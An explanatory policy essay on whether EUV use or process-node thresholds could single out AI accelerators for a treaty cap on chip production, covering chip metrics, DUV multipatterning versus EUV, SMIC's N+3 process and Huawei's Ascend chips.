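# Whether EUV Lithography and Leading-Edge Process Nodes Separate AI Accelerators from Other Chips

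## What a cap on AI chip production has to tell apart

An AI accelerator is a chip designed mainly for the matrix arithmetic used to train and run AI models. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs are the best-known examples, and Huawei's Ascend line is a Chinese counterpart. Developers need thousands of accelerators to build a frontier model, so proposals to limit AI development often start with the chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would track new AI chips from production onwards. Other proposals would cap the number of AI chips made worldwide.

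A cap needs a rule for telling AI accelerators from the other chips that fabs make, most of which go into products such as phones, cars and laptops. One option is to classify chips by how they are made rather than by what they do. The cap might cover every chip made with a particular generation of manufacturing process, called a node, or a newer one, such as "7 nm" and below. Or it might cover every chip that extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines print. These are the most advanced machines for printing circuit patterns, and their light has a shorter wavelength than the deep ultraviolet (DUV) light of older machines, so they print finer lines.

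### From design to finished chip

A chip starts as a design, a computer file that fixes the place of every transistor and wire. A mask maker turns the file into a mask set, plates that each carry the pattern for one exposure. In the factory, or fab, a lithography machine projects a pattern onto a wafer, a thin disk of silicon with a light-sensitive coating. Other machines then etch away or deposit material where the pattern allows, and the cycle repeats for the next layer. An advanced chip takes hundreds of process steps on dozens of distinct machines, according to *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, an explainer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank.

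The finished wafer holds many copies of one rectangular circuit, which a saw separates into individual dies. STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, took apart two phone processors and measured die areas of about 140 square millimetres for Huawei's Kirin 9030 and about 29 for MediaTek's Helio G99, a chip for cheap phones. These areas imply that a 300-millimetre wafer, the standard size for advanced chips, has room for roughly 450 dies of the Kirin's size or 2,300 of the Helio's, including faulty ones.

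In packaging, the last step, a plant mounts the die on a base that connects it to a circuit board, often together with memory. Accelerators and phone chips do look different here. Modern GPUs have stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) right beside the processor, as TSMC's chief scientist Philip Wong explained in a talk that McLellan wrote up in *DAC 2020* (2020). The Kirin 9030 has ordinary phone memory on top of the processor. Its package contains no silicon connecting layer, which STEEL Team and colleagues attribute to cost, since a phone chip doesn't need the bandwidth.

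Usually one company designs a chip and another manufactures it. Nvidia and Apple design chips and have other companies make them. So does HiSilicon, Huawei's design arm, which designs both the Kirin phone processors and the Ascend accelerators. A company that runs fabs for such customers is called a foundry. The leading foundry is Taiwan's TSMC, which makes only its customers' chips, and the leading one in China is SMIC. A few firms still do both, and *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021) gives Intel as the American example.

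This makes it hard to single out AI accelerators with a rule based on process or machine. A lithography machine prints whatever pattern is on the mask inside it. TSMC lists high-performance computing, smartphones and cars among the uses of its N7 process, and nothing about the process ties a production line to one of them. Inside the fab, an accelerator differs from other chips mostly in its mask set, and an outsider can't tell from the node or the machine which mask set is in use.

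### Node names and what engineers can measure

A process node is a generation of chip-making process that a manufacturer sells under a name such as "7 nm", "N5" or "18A". The name used to be a length on the chip. According to Moore's 2020 article *The Node Is Nonsense*, the gate length (the distance current crosses inside a transistor) and the metal half-pitch (half the distance from one wire to the next) were roughly equal through the 1970s and 1980s, and that shared number became the name of the node. Each generation cut this length by about 30 percent, which halved the area of a transistor (0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.49) and so doubled the number that fit in the same space.

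In the mid-1990s the two dimensions began to differ. The "130 nm" node had 70 nm gates. By 2011 Intel's "22 nm" node had 26 nm gates, a 40 nm half-pitch and 8 nm fins (the upright slivers of silicon that carry the current). Some later names don't reflect any reduction in size. Samsung's 4LPX, which the company sells as a 4 nm process, has the same dimensions as its 5 nm process, according to TechInsights' *Nanometer Nonsense*. Wong told a chip conference that node names are "like models in a car," DV Hardware reported.

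The Belgian research centre imec expects the spacing between gates, the main dimension, to stop shrinking in 2030, while its node names continue down to "0.3 nm" in 2038, according to Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*. A cap on "7 nm and below" would therefore depend on a label that the foundry chooses.

Engineers have two better measures: gate pitch, the distance from one transistor's gate to the next, and metal pitch, the distance from one wire to the next in the tightest wiring layer. Their product is a rough minimum area for a transistor. In the industry roadmap that Moore cites, "5 nm" chips have a gate pitch of 48 nm and a metal pitch of 36 nm. That works out to 1,728 square nanometres per transistor, or about 579 million transistors in a square millimetre if they were packed that tightly.

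No real chip gets near that. The densest memory array that TSMC had reported on its 5 nm process held 286 million transistors per square millimetre, and memory is the densest part of a chip. For ordinary logic, STEEL Team and colleagues take about 138 million as the density of TSMC's N5. Multiplying the pitches also leaves out the design of the logic cells, as Intel objected in TelecomTV's *Let's clear up the node naming mess*. Cell design accounts for a lot of recent progress.

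The third measure, transistors per square millimetre, depends on which circuit one counts. A common convention, from Mark Bohr, then at Intel, averages the density of a simple four-transistor logic gate with that of a more complex circuit that stores one bit. STEEL Team and colleagues weight the two at 60 and 40 percent. By this measure, SMIC's N+3 process reaches 113.4 million and TSMC's N6 reaches 107.7 million. Both have a gate pitch of 57 nm and belong to the 7nm class, meaning processes with density near that of TSMC's N7 and N6.

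A single measurement can still mislead. The tightest metal pitch is 32.5 nm on N+3, the Chinese "7 nm" process, and 36 nm on the first processors from Intel's 18A, a process whose name suggests 1.8 nm. N+3 has the smaller pitch, but it fits 38 percent fewer transistors into a square millimetre than 18A's high-density cells do.

### Measuring an accelerator

Definitions of AI chips based on purpose quickly become vague. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Comments on AI Diffusion IFR* (2025) identifies accelerators by the applications they serve, from language processing to autonomous systems. Scher and colleagues start from chips "designed primarily for AI computations", allow for other hardware that users could repurpose, and then concede that "there isn't a bright line" between AI chips and the rest. The Kirin 9030, for example, is a phone processor, but it includes a neural processing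 unit, in effect a small accelerator for the phone's AI features.

Performance is easier to pin down. The US export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, uses a score called total processing performance, or TPP. The legal text in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the formula:

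TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate, in trillions per second, of multiply-accumulate steps, each of which multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. Matrix arithmetic consists almost entirely of such steps. The factor of 2 is there because datasheets usually count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. Bit length is the size in bits of the numbers being multiplied. If a chip has several processing units, their scores are added together.

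Take the H100, the Nvidia accelerator that has become the yardstick. Nvidia lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second for it. That figure relies on sparsity, a shortcut that skips some multiplications by zero, and a footnote in an earlier datasheet from Nvidia (2024) tells the reader to halve it for ordinary work. The US rule counts only ordinary, "dense" arithmetic. Half of 1,979 is 989 after rounding down, and since a datasheet figure already includes the factor of 2, what remains is

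989 × 16 = 15,824.

Multiplying by bit length keeps a chip from scoring much higher just because it runs faster on shorter numbers. At 8 bits the H100 runs twice as fast, but each operation counts for half as much, so its score hardly changes. At 64 bits its matrix units perform only 67 trillion operations per second, for a score of 4,288. If the score differs between formats, the highest one counts. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced an older score, "bits × TOPS", with TPP after a commenter objected that the industry had no consistent definition of an "operation".

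Scher and colleagues use the H100's TPP as a unit, the H100-equivalent. A chip with a TPP of 4,800, one of the US control thresholds, is about 0.3 H100-equivalents. The unit excludes memory, which also limits an accelerator's performance, but they judge that operations per second matter more.

A TPP threshold that ignored process nodes would be harder to apply to production than to exports. In August 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security still required applicants for export licences on advanced AI chips to state the chips' TPP. An exporter can do so because it ships a known product with a datasheet, and the US rule takes the peak rate to be the highest one the manufacturer claims. A production cap has to work earlier, in the fab, where an inspector finds wafers and masks. To work out TPP from those, the inspector would need the designer's files or would have to take a lot on trust.

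### Why the factory looks like a good place for a line

Fabs are few and very large. IAPS estimates that a new one costs $10–20 billion, with equipment making up 70–80 percent of that. Costs this high have reduced the number of companies pursuing the smallest nodes. GlobalFoundries, which Khan ranks as the top operator of foundries on US soil, announced in 2018 that it would stop at its 12 nm node. By 2020 Moore counted only Intel, Samsung and TSMC still in the race, though SMIC has since reached the 7 nm class. A treaty body could plausibly keep a list of every advanced fab in the world.

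The machines are even easier to list, at least at the top end, because the Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of EUV machines, which cost up to nearly $400 million each. Including the older DUV types, ASML sold only 380 new lithography systems in 2024 and 300 in 2025 (ASML, 2026). A single wafer of Helio-sized dies holds more than three times as many chips as the 680 machines sold in those two years.

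### Four tests for a line

That makes node and equipment easy to check, but they may still sort chips incorrectly. A proposed dividing line can fail in four ways, and each gives us a test to apply.

A cap based on process node or EUV use can miss accelerators that a foundry made on an older node or without EUV. These missed accelerators are best counted in H100-equivalents. Missing ten chips that each run at a tenth of an H100's speed matters about as much as missing one H100, but a raw count would make it look ten times worse.

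A cap based on process node can also catch chips that nobody meant to cap. If phone processors fall on the capped side, a limit tight enough to hold back accelerators may also restrict the supply of phones, unless the treaty has a second rule exempting them. Reducing the risk of missing accelerators increases the risk of catching other chips, because moving the line from "5 nm" to "7 nm" can only bring more of both under the cap. Node would work well as a line if nearly all accelerators fell on one side of some point on the scale and nearly all other chips fell on the other.

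The line may also have to work for a long time, because Scher and colleagues have in mind a halt that might last decades. A line that sorts chips well in its first year may not do so in its tenth. SMIC's N+3 process already hints at this problem. It doesn't use EUV, but it is slightly denser than TSMC's N6, which does. A cap defined by EUV use would therefore miss N+3 chips that a cap defined by N6's density would cover.

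Finally, an inspector has to be able to tell which side of the line a chip or a fab is on. Node names are a poor guide because the foundry chooses them. Density is better, but measuring it means cutting a chip open and putting it under an electron microscope, and STEEL Team and colleagues warn that their smallest measurements come from a handful of cuts. Equipment should work best, but an inspector will probably have to go into the fab to check it. From their cross-sections, the same team could tell how many rounds of patterning a layer had probably needed, but they did not attribute any layer to EUV, even on N6.

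## How DUV and EUV machines print a chip's smallest features

A cap on chips made with EUV would cover AI accelerators only if fabs used EUV to make them. Whether fabs need EUV depends partly on how finely each type of machine can print. In one exposure, an EUV machine can print lines almost three times as close together as a DUV machine can. But a fab with only DUV machines can reach many of the same dimensions by making a layer in several rounds of patterning, which is how SMIC makes its 7nm-class chips.

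### The finest pattern from one exposure

The Rayleigh criterion gives the limit on how fine a pattern a lithography machine's optics can project onto the wafer. ASML writes it as

CD = k1 × λ / NA

CD, the critical dimension, is the smallest feature the machine can print. For evenly spaced lines it is the half-pitch. λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can collect. The factor k1 covers everything else that affects the result, such as the angle of the illumination and the chemistry of the light-sensitive coating, and it can't fall below 0.25.

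That floor comes from diffraction. A pattern of lines splits light into several beams, and the closer the lines, the wider the beams spread. The optics must collect at least two neighbouring beams, because a single beam carries no information about the line spacing. For a pitch p, the sines of the two beams' angles differ by λ/p. The optics accept a difference of at most 2 × NA, with one beam at each edge of the lens. So p can't be smaller than λ / (2 × NA), which makes the smallest half-pitch 0.25 × λ / NA.

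The best DUV machines use 193 nm light and reach an NA of 1.35, according to ASML's *Lenses & mirrors*. A lens working in air can't exceed 1, so these machines keep a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which is why engineers call the method immersion lithography. With a realistic k1 of 0.28, the half-pitch is

0.28 × 193 / 1.35 ≈ 40 nm,

for a pitch of 80 nm. The chip industry's own roadmap, ITRS's *Lithography* (2011), put the limit of a single optical exposure at the same 40 nm half-pitch. Levenson, who edited a lithography trade magazine, gives the 1.35 lens a nominal resolution of 38 nm, which corresponds to a k1 of 0.27. Even at 0.25 the pitch would be 71 nm, so better illumination and software can't take a single DUV exposure much further.

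EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm. Almost everything absorbs it, including glass and air, so an EUV machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. To produce the light, a laser hits falling droplets of tin and turns them into plasma, 50,000 times a second, as ASML's *Light & lasers* describes. The standard EUV machines have an NA of only 0.33. With a k1 of 0.35, the half-pitch is

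0.35 × 13.5 / 0.33 ≈ 14.3 nm,

for a pitch of about 29 nm. ASML rates one of these machines, the NXE:3400C, at 13 nm, or a 26 nm pitch. The wavelength is 14 times shorter than DUV's, but the smaller aperture gives back most of that advantage. ASML's newest EUV machines have an NA of 0.55, which at the same k1 would bring the pitch down to about 17 nm.

### Making one layer in several rounds

Suppose a fab has only DUV machines and wants wires at a 40 nm pitch. The most direct method is to print half the lines at a time. The fab prints every other line at an 80 nm pitch and etches those lines into a hard layer underneath. It then recoats the wafer, changes the mask and prints the missing lines in the gaps. This method, called litho-etch-litho-etch (LELE), halves the pitch in principle, according to the trade website SemiWiki, but Semiconductor Engineering's *7nm Lithography Choices* puts the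 reduction at 30 percent, which would turn 80 nm into 56 nm. Alignment is probably part of the reason for the difference, since the second set of lines has to land midway between the first.

Self-aligned double patterning (SADP) avoids that problem by getting both sets of lines from one exposure:

1. The fab prints lines at an 80 nm pitch and etches them into a temporary layer. These temporary lines are the mandrels.
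2. It deposits a thin, even film over the whole surface, covering the tops and sides of the mandrels and the floor between them.
3. It etches straight down. This clears the film from the flat surfaces but leaves it on the sides of the mandrels, where it stands as tall as the mandrel itself. The strips that remain are the spacers.
4. It removes the mandrels with a chemistry that doesn't attack the spacers.
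5. It uses the free-standing spacers as a mask and etches their pattern into the layer below.

Each mandrel has two sides, so each printed line leaves two spacers, and the pitch falls from 80 nm to 40 nm. The new lines' width depends on the film's thickness, which a fab can control much more finely than it can print.

The lines are evenly spaced only if the mandrel width plus the spacer width equals half the original pitch. For an 80 nm pitch, a 25 nm mandrel and a 15 nm spacer meet this condition. If the mandrels are 2 nm too wide, the center-to-center distances between neighboring lines alternate between 42 and 38 nm. The trade magazine Semiconductor Digest calls this variation "pitch walk" and says it leads to unequal line widths and can disrupt the etching that follows.

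Self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP) runs the spacer steps twice. The pattern from the first spacers provides the mandrels for a second set, so each printed line becomes four. SPIE's *Self-aligned quadruple patterning to meet requirements for fins with high density* describes one research team's recipe. The team printed lines at a 90 nm pitch with a DUV immersion machine and transferred them into a mandrel. It deposited silicon dioxide, opened it with a fluorine plasma, and removed the mandrel with an oxygen plasma. After an acid clean, it deposited and opened a second film, then removed the second mandrel with a chlorine plasma. The single exposure required two depositions, four plasma etches and a clean before the pattern went into the silicon.

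Quadruple patterning divided the 90 nm pitch by four, producing fins at a 22.5 nm pitch. The fins were 7 nm wide at the top, and their pitch walk (uneven spacing) averaged only 0.5 nm. Edge roughness was a bigger problem, at about 2.2 nm after patterning.

A DUV machine with SAQP can therefore make lines closer together than a standard EUV machine can in one exposure. In *SMIC's SAQP + LELE Patterning Approach*, the lithography blogger chentfred puts the limit for immersion machines at a 19 nm pitch, a quarter of the 76 nm pitch that the lens can just resolve.

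### Cutting the lines and aligning the masks

Spacers produce long parallel lines, but the wires in a circuit have to stop and start. A fab therefore needs extra exposures with cut masks, which mark where to remove a piece of line, or with block masks, which stop the etch from forming the line there. In 2016, when chipmakers were still choosing how to make their 7 nm chips, Harry Levinson of GlobalFoundries told Semiconductor Engineering that he could make "nice lines and spaces" optically. He was more worried about how many cuts he would need and where they would land.

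In October 2024, SMIC filed a patent application for a layer with a minimum pitch of 24 nm. One mask would define the original lines, and up to four more would cut and block them, according to chentfred. A usable layer could therefore need five exposures, even though making the lines takes only one.

Each extra mask also has to line up with what is already on the wafer, and overlay error is the distance by which it misses. Wires at a 40 nm pitch can have 20 nm lines and 20 nm gaps. A cut has to go all the way through one line without touching the next, so each edge of the cut should fall in the middle of a gap, with 10 nm to spare on either side. At a 32.5 nm pitch, only about 8 nm is left to absorb overlay error, pitch walk, rough edges and errors in the size of the cut. AnandTech's *ASML Ships Twinscan NXT:2000i Scanner for 7nm and 5nm DUV* reports that ASML worked to an overlay requirement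 of 3.5 nm on finished products for 7 nm nodes and 2.4 nm for 5 nm nodes.

Fabs can loosen this constraint by making alternate lines from different materials. An etch that removes one material leaves the other alone, so a cut can safely overlap the neighbouring line. But each material then needs its own set of cuts, according to SemiWiki.

DUV machines can align layers precisely. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2100i* lists the immersion machine's overlay, or alignment error between layers, as 0.9 nm when the same machine prints both layers and 1.3 nm when two matched machines share the work. The corresponding figures for the NXE:3400C, an older EUV machine, are 1.4 and 1.5 nm. Alignment is harder in DUV multipatterning because there are more masks to align. If a fab aligns two masks separately to the same earlier layer, and each has an independent error of 1.3 nm, the typical error between the two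 is √2 × 1.3, or about 1.8 nm.

### SMIC's N+3, layer by layer

The Kirin 9030, a chip on sale that is made with SMIC's N+3 process, illustrates all of this. STEEL Team and colleagues cut through the chip and measured the pitch of its layers. Chipmakers number the wiring layers from the bottom up, so M0 is the layer just above the transistors. Multiplying each pitch by two or four gives the pitch that SMIC's DUV machines would have had to print.

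| Layer on N+3 | Pitch on the chip | Pitch in the exposure | Likely method |
|---|---|---|---|
| M4 to M6 | 80–82 nm | 80–82 nm | Single exposure |
| M2 | 40 nm | 80 nm | Double patterning (SADP) |
| M1 | 38 nm | 76 nm | Double patterning (SADP) |
| M0 | 32.5 nm | 130 nm | Quadruple patterning (SAQP) |
| Fins | about 32 nm | 128 nm | Quadruple patterning (SAQP) |

These choices follow closely from the Rayleigh formula. M4 to M6 are at the limit of a single exposure, and M2 is at the same limit after one halving of the pitch. M1 goes slightly further and needs a k1 of 0.27, the nominal limit of the lens. Making M0 by double patterning would have required SMIC to print a 65 nm pitch with a k1 of 0.23, which is below the physical minimum, so a second round of spacers was the natural alternative. Measurements support this explanation, as the M0 lines alternate in width between 21.5 and 24 nm,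 which STEEL Team and colleagues interpret as a trace of quadruple patterning.

In 2011, the ITRS roadmap projected that flash memory would start reaching the limits of optical methods at a 22 nm half-pitch. SMIC's M0 metal layer has a half-pitch of about 16 nm.

SMIC makes its wires by filling trenches with copper. In M0, the tightest layer, the trenches are visibly narrower at the bottom than at the top and have a foot of lining material where they meet the layer below. Some of the taper is deliberate, because it helps copper fill the trench without leaving voids, but STEEL Team and colleagues attribute its size to the tight pitch and the depth of the trench. The fins don't suggest poor workmanship, though, because they are taller, narrower and less rounded than those on TSMC's N6, all of which should help the transistors.

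N+3 also seems to offer designers fewer cell libraries, the sets of ready-made logic blocks from which they assemble a chip. N6 has a compact library with two fins per transistor and a faster one with three, but the team found only the two-fin kind in the Kirin. The team attributes this to SMIC's smaller customer base and China's limited design software, so the difference is weak evidence about lithography.

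SMIC's N+3 is about 5 percent denser than TSMC's N6 at the same gate pitch. The difference in cell height, 228 nm on N+3 and 240 nm on N6, accounts for the whole lead (240 / 228 ≈ 1.05). SMIC saves height partly by placing the gate contact directly above the working part of the transistor instead of beside it, which TSMC doesn't do on N6. Cell layout therefore contributes a good deal to SMIC's higher density, along with finer printing.

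N+3 isn't a 5 nm process, however. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) found it "significantly less scaled" than the commercial 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. Figures from STEEL Team and colleagues also show that N+3 is about 18 percent less dense than TSMC's N5. TechInsights and SemiAnalysis, the firm behind the STEEL lab, compete for the same customers, so their agreement makes the finding more convincing. A TechInsights analyst also expected the tight metal layers to cause significant yield problems, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest mobile is armed with China's most advanced process node*. The same article concludes that the dimensions of SMIC's transistors had hardly changed since N+2, but the later teardown contradicts this, finding that the gate pitch had shrunk by 9.5 percent.

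SMIC's earlier 7nm-class processes had larger dimensions. TechInsights found the first, N+1, in a Bitcoin-mining chip. Jones (2022), in *Does SMIC have 7nm and if so, what does it mean*, points out that its gate and M2 pitches match those of TSMC's 10 nm process. WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC 5-Nanometer Update* lists that process's gate pitch as 66 nm and its tightest metal pitch as 42 nm. SMIC compensated for the wide pitches with short cells, and Jones puts the density at 89 million transistors per square millimeter.

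The percentages in the N+3 teardown imply that N+2 had a gate pitch of 63 nm, an M2 pitch of 42 nm and a cell height of 252 nm. If cell designs stayed similar, N+2's density would be about 93 million transistors per square millimeter. Its M0 pitch was about 40 nm, so double patterning would have been enough for that layer. A wiring layer first needed quadruple patterning at N+3.

### TSMC's 7 nm generation with and without EUV

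TSMC could buy EUV machines but used only DUV for N7, its first 7 nm process, which went into volume production in 2018. N7+, TSMC's first EUV process, followed in the second quarter of 2019 with 15 to 20 percent more density than N7, according to TSMC (2019). N6, which also uses EUV, came in 2020.

| Process | Layers printed with EUV | Gate pitch | M2 pitch | Million transistors per mm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
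| SMIC N+1 | None | 66 nm | 42 nm | 89 |
| SMIC N+2 | None | 63 nm | 42 nm | about 93 |
| SMIC N+3 | None | 57 nm | 40 nm | 113.4 |
| TSMC N7 | None | 57 nm | 40 nm | 91.2 |
| TSMC N7+ | 4 or 5 | – | – | 105–109 |
| TSMC N6 | Up to 5 | 57 nm | about 40 nm | 107.7 |

The N7+ densities come from applying TSMC's percentages to WikiChip Fuse's N7 figure. TSMC promised that N6 would be 18 percent denser than N7, which would give 107.6 million transistors per square millimeter, almost exactly what STEEL Team and colleagues measured. The EUV layer counts are less certain. Shilov (2019) reports four for N7+, while SemiWiki estimates about five. The N6 count comes from The Mobile Indian, a phone news site.

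Few customers adopted N7+. Its design rules, which set the shapes and spacings a designer may use, differed from N7's, so customers couldn't reuse their N7 designs without changes. TSMC spoke of multiple customers in 2019, but STEEL Team and colleagues say that Huawei was the only one. N6 used N7's rules again, and WikiChip Fuse reports that EUV let TSMC replace groups of two to four masks with one on that node.

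This compatibility is a problem for a dividing line based on EUV. TSMC says that a customer can move an existing N7 design to N6 with the same die size and gain only from the simpler manufacturing. The N7 and N6 chips would then have the same circuit and area, but a cap on chips made with EUV would cover only the N6 chips.

Fabs adopt EUV layer by layer. Shilov reports up to 14 EUV layers on N5, the first TSMC process to use EUV widely. WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC Details 5 nm* estimates that N5 takes about 81 masks, so more than four in five exposures still happen on other machines, mostly because of cost. Mark Phillips of Intel told Semiconductor Engineering in 2016 that an EUV exposure had to replace at least three DUV masks, along with the steps around them, to pay for itself. Any rule that mentions EUV therefore has to specify whether a single EUV layer is enough to put a chip under the cap.

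### What EUV saves in steps and error margin

The best comparison of the two routes is a chart that TSMC presented at a conference in 2019. It showed each process's mask count relative to that of N16, the company's 16 nm process, and included a hypothetical N5 made without EUV. TSMC gave no absolute numbers, so WikiChip Fuse estimated them by measuring the bars and assuming about 60 masks for N16.

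| Process | Relative to N16 | Estimated masks |
|---|---|---|
| N7, without EUV | 1.45 | 87 |
| N5, with EUV | 1.35 | 81 |
| N5, if made without EUV | 1.91 | 115 |

SemiWiki's report on the same presentation gives lower totals of 78 masks for N7 and 70 for N5. Scaling those by TSMC's ratios gives about 103 for an N5 without EUV. Both sets of numbers show a saving of 33 or 34 masks. With 14 EUV layers, each EUV mask therefore replaces about 3.4 DUV masks. TSMC's paper put the figure at more than four, but its presenter said more than three, which fits the chart better.

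EUV saves more masks on some layers than it does on average. *TSMC Unveils Details of 5nm CMOS Production Technology Platform Featuring EUV* (Draper, 2020) describes a metal layer where one EUV mask replaced five immersion masks and printed a sharper pattern with fewer defects.

Before anyone had put EUV into production, ASML estimated a larger reduction for 7 nm, from 34 lithography steps with immersion to 9 with EUV. Since N7 has around 80 masks, that estimate can only cover some of the layers. It was also based on using EUV alone, whereas TSMC went on to use EUV for only a handful of layers at 7 nm. The measured chart is therefore the better guide. SemiWiki argues that two DUV exposures can cost less than one EUV exposure, so using fewer masks doesn't necessarily lower the cost.

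EUV also leaves more room for error at a given pitch. At the 32.5 nm pitch of SMIC's M0 wires, a standard EUV machine would need a k1 of 0.40, well above the 0.25 minimum. The fab wouldn't need spacers to make the lines, so it would avoid the pitch walk that spacers cause. If the same exposure also formed the ends of the lines, there would be no cut masks to misalign. SemiWiki doubts that one exposure could do both, and assumes a separate cut even for EUV at a 40 nm pitch. TSMC's metal layer is evidence that a separate cut isn't always needed, because its single EUV mask replaced the cuts too. James, a chip analyst, estimates that the layer had a pitch of about 30 nm and would otherwise have needed quadruple patterning or three rounds of litho-etch, plus a couple of cut masks.

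The margin shrinks again as EUV nears its own limits. An EUV photon carries 14 times the energy of a DUV photon, so the same dose contains a fourteenth as many photons. Random variation in their number, relative to the total, is nearly four times as large (√14 ≈ 3.7), so some features get too little light and others too much. In the worst case, lines go missing or run together, according to the IRDS roadmap's *Lithography & Patterning* (2023). SemiWiki expects this randomness to push fabs towards two EUV exposures below a half-pitch of about 17 nm, and SMIC's M0 is already slightly below that.

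IRDS therefore expects fabs to use both EUV and multipatterning, choosing between them for each layer. Intel has already combined the two. SemiAnalysis reports that one of Intel's metal layers took three exposures on standard EUV machines and more than 40 process steps, until Intel switched to a single exposure on a 0.55-NA machine. So even clear signs of double or quadruple patterning in a chip don't prove that its maker lacked EUV.

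## AI accelerators made without EUV or on older nodes

Huawei's Kirin 9030 shows that a fab without EUV can make a decent phone chip. Companies have also sold AI accelerators made without EUV for years, although these are harder to make because they need several times as much silicon and a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. Nvidia sold them until 2022, and Huawei almost certainly does now. A cap on chips made with EUV would cover none of these accelerators. A cap on "7 nm and below" would cover most of them, but not two American accelerators that Groq and Cerebras designed for 14 nm and 16 nm processes.

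### Huawei's Ascend chips

Huawei's first big accelerator, the Ascend 910 of 2019, used EUV. TSMC made its compute die on N7+, with a few EUV layers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined*. The die measured 14.6 by 31.25 mm, or 456 mm², and shared its package with an input-output die and four stacks of HBM. The use of N7+ fits the finding of STEEL Team and colleagues that Huawei was the only N7+ customer. Huawei rated the chip at 256 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 256 × 16 = 4,096, about a quarter of an H100. TSMC stopped working for Huawei in late 2020 because of US export controls, so a cap on EUV chips would have covered the original Ascend 910 and probably none of its successors.

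The next version, the 910B, has a much larger die of 666 square millimetres but only 25 cores, down from 32. SMIC's lower transistor density appears to explain only part of the growth. SMIC's N+1 has about 89 million transistors per square millimetre and N7+ about 107 million, so the old design would have grown to roughly 456 × 107 / 89 ≈ 548 square millimetres. The 910B is more than 100 square millimetres larger than that despite having fewer cores, which suggests that Huawei made the cores bigger. Tom's Hardware thinks this unlikely and attributes the growth to the lower density. xpu.pub's *Huawei's Ascend 910C and 384-NPU CloudMatrix Fill China's AI Void*, however, also describes the cores as revamped. It estimates 25 percent more throughput than the 910, which would be 320 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or a TPP of 5,120.

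The 910C puts two such dies in one package. *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025), a keynote by Huawei's rotating chairman, gives the speed of a machine with 384 910Cs as up to 300 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion floating-point operations per second), which comes to 781 trillion operations per second per chip. Xu didn't mention the number format, but the research group Epoch AI notes that the 910C has no native 8-bit floating-point format, so the figure is probably for 16-bit operations. The TPP is then about 12,500, or 0.79 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's conversion of Huawei's 2026 output into H100-equivalents implies the same value for a 910C.

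Other estimates are lower. For example, xpu.pub puts the 910C at about 60 percent of an H100, close to what two dies at 320 trillion operations per second would give. Part of the difference may arise because the chips come in several speed grades. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) lists four versions of the 910B alone.

In 2026 Huawei moved to the Ascend 950, which comes in two versions with the same compute die. The 950PR is for recommendation systems and for prefill, the stage in which a model reads its input. The 950DT is for training and for decoding, the stage in which a model writes its answer. According to Xu, both versions run at one petaflop at 8 bits and two at 4 bits, which gives a TPP of 8,000 at either precision.

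| Chip | Foundry and process | Compute dies | Trillion operations per second | TPP | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910 | TSMC N7+, with EUV | 1 × 456 mm² | 256 (16-bit) | 4,096 | 32 GB |
| 910B | SMIC, probably N+1, and TSMC 7 nm | 1 × 666 mm² | about 320 (16-bit) | about 5,100 | 64 GB |
| 910C | TSMC 7 nm, probably also SMIC | 2 × about 665 mm² | about 780 (16-bit) | about 12,500 | 128 GB, 3.2 TB/s |
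| 950PR | SMIC, most likely N+3 | 2 × about 400 mm² | 1,000 (8-bit) | 8,000 | 128 GB, 1.6 TB/s |
| 950DT | SMIC, most likely N+3 | 2 × about 400 mm² | 1,000 (8-bit) | 8,000 | 144 GB, 4 TB/s |

Huawei's newest chips have 36 percent lower TPP than the 910C and about 40 percent less compute silicon. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank the dies to get more working dies from each wafer, since it had to rely on SMIC after losing access to TSMC. The drop in TPP therefore seems to result from making the chips in China.

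It is unclear whether Huawei's 950PR uses HBM, which complicates using HBM to recognise accelerators. Huawei calls the chip's memory a low-cost HBM of its own design. Epoch AI suspects that it is closer to LPDDR, the kind of memory in phones, because a purported photograph shows the memory modules too far from the compute dies for HBM. Huawei's monitoring software lists 128 GB under "HBM" on the 950PR that Shan and Patel tested, but this is Huawei's own label and doesn't confirm the memory type. The 950DT probably does use HBM because it needs the bandwidth.

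### Who made the dies

TechInsights (2025) announced in August that it had analysed a 910C and had taken apart a 910B the year before. Its findings became public through press coverage, including Notebookcheck's *TSMC die and Samsung memory confirmed in Huawei 910C*, which reports that the 910C held TSMC dies and older HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix. TSMC replied that this was the same die TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, and that production and sales had stopped since then.

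TSMC's reply also suggests that at least one Ascend 910B contained a TSMC die, because the Ascend chip that TechInsights examined in 2024 was a 910B. Tom's Hardware reports only that the 910B is believed to be made on SMIC's N+1 process. Huawei probably used both foundries, so a 910B is proof of SMIC's abilities only if opening it shows that SMIC made the die.

Huawei couldn't legally order these dies from TSMC, so it bought about $500 million of 7 nm wafers in 2024 through Sophgo, which Epoch AI describes as a shell company. Notebookcheck reports that the wafers were enough for nearly three million Ascend chips. If that figure assumes one die per chip, they were enough for about half as many 910Cs, which use two dies each. Notebookcheck also reports that Huawei produces the 910C at SMIC. Epoch AI says only that "many" of the dies came from TSMC, and a teardown of one chip can't establish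 what share each foundry made.

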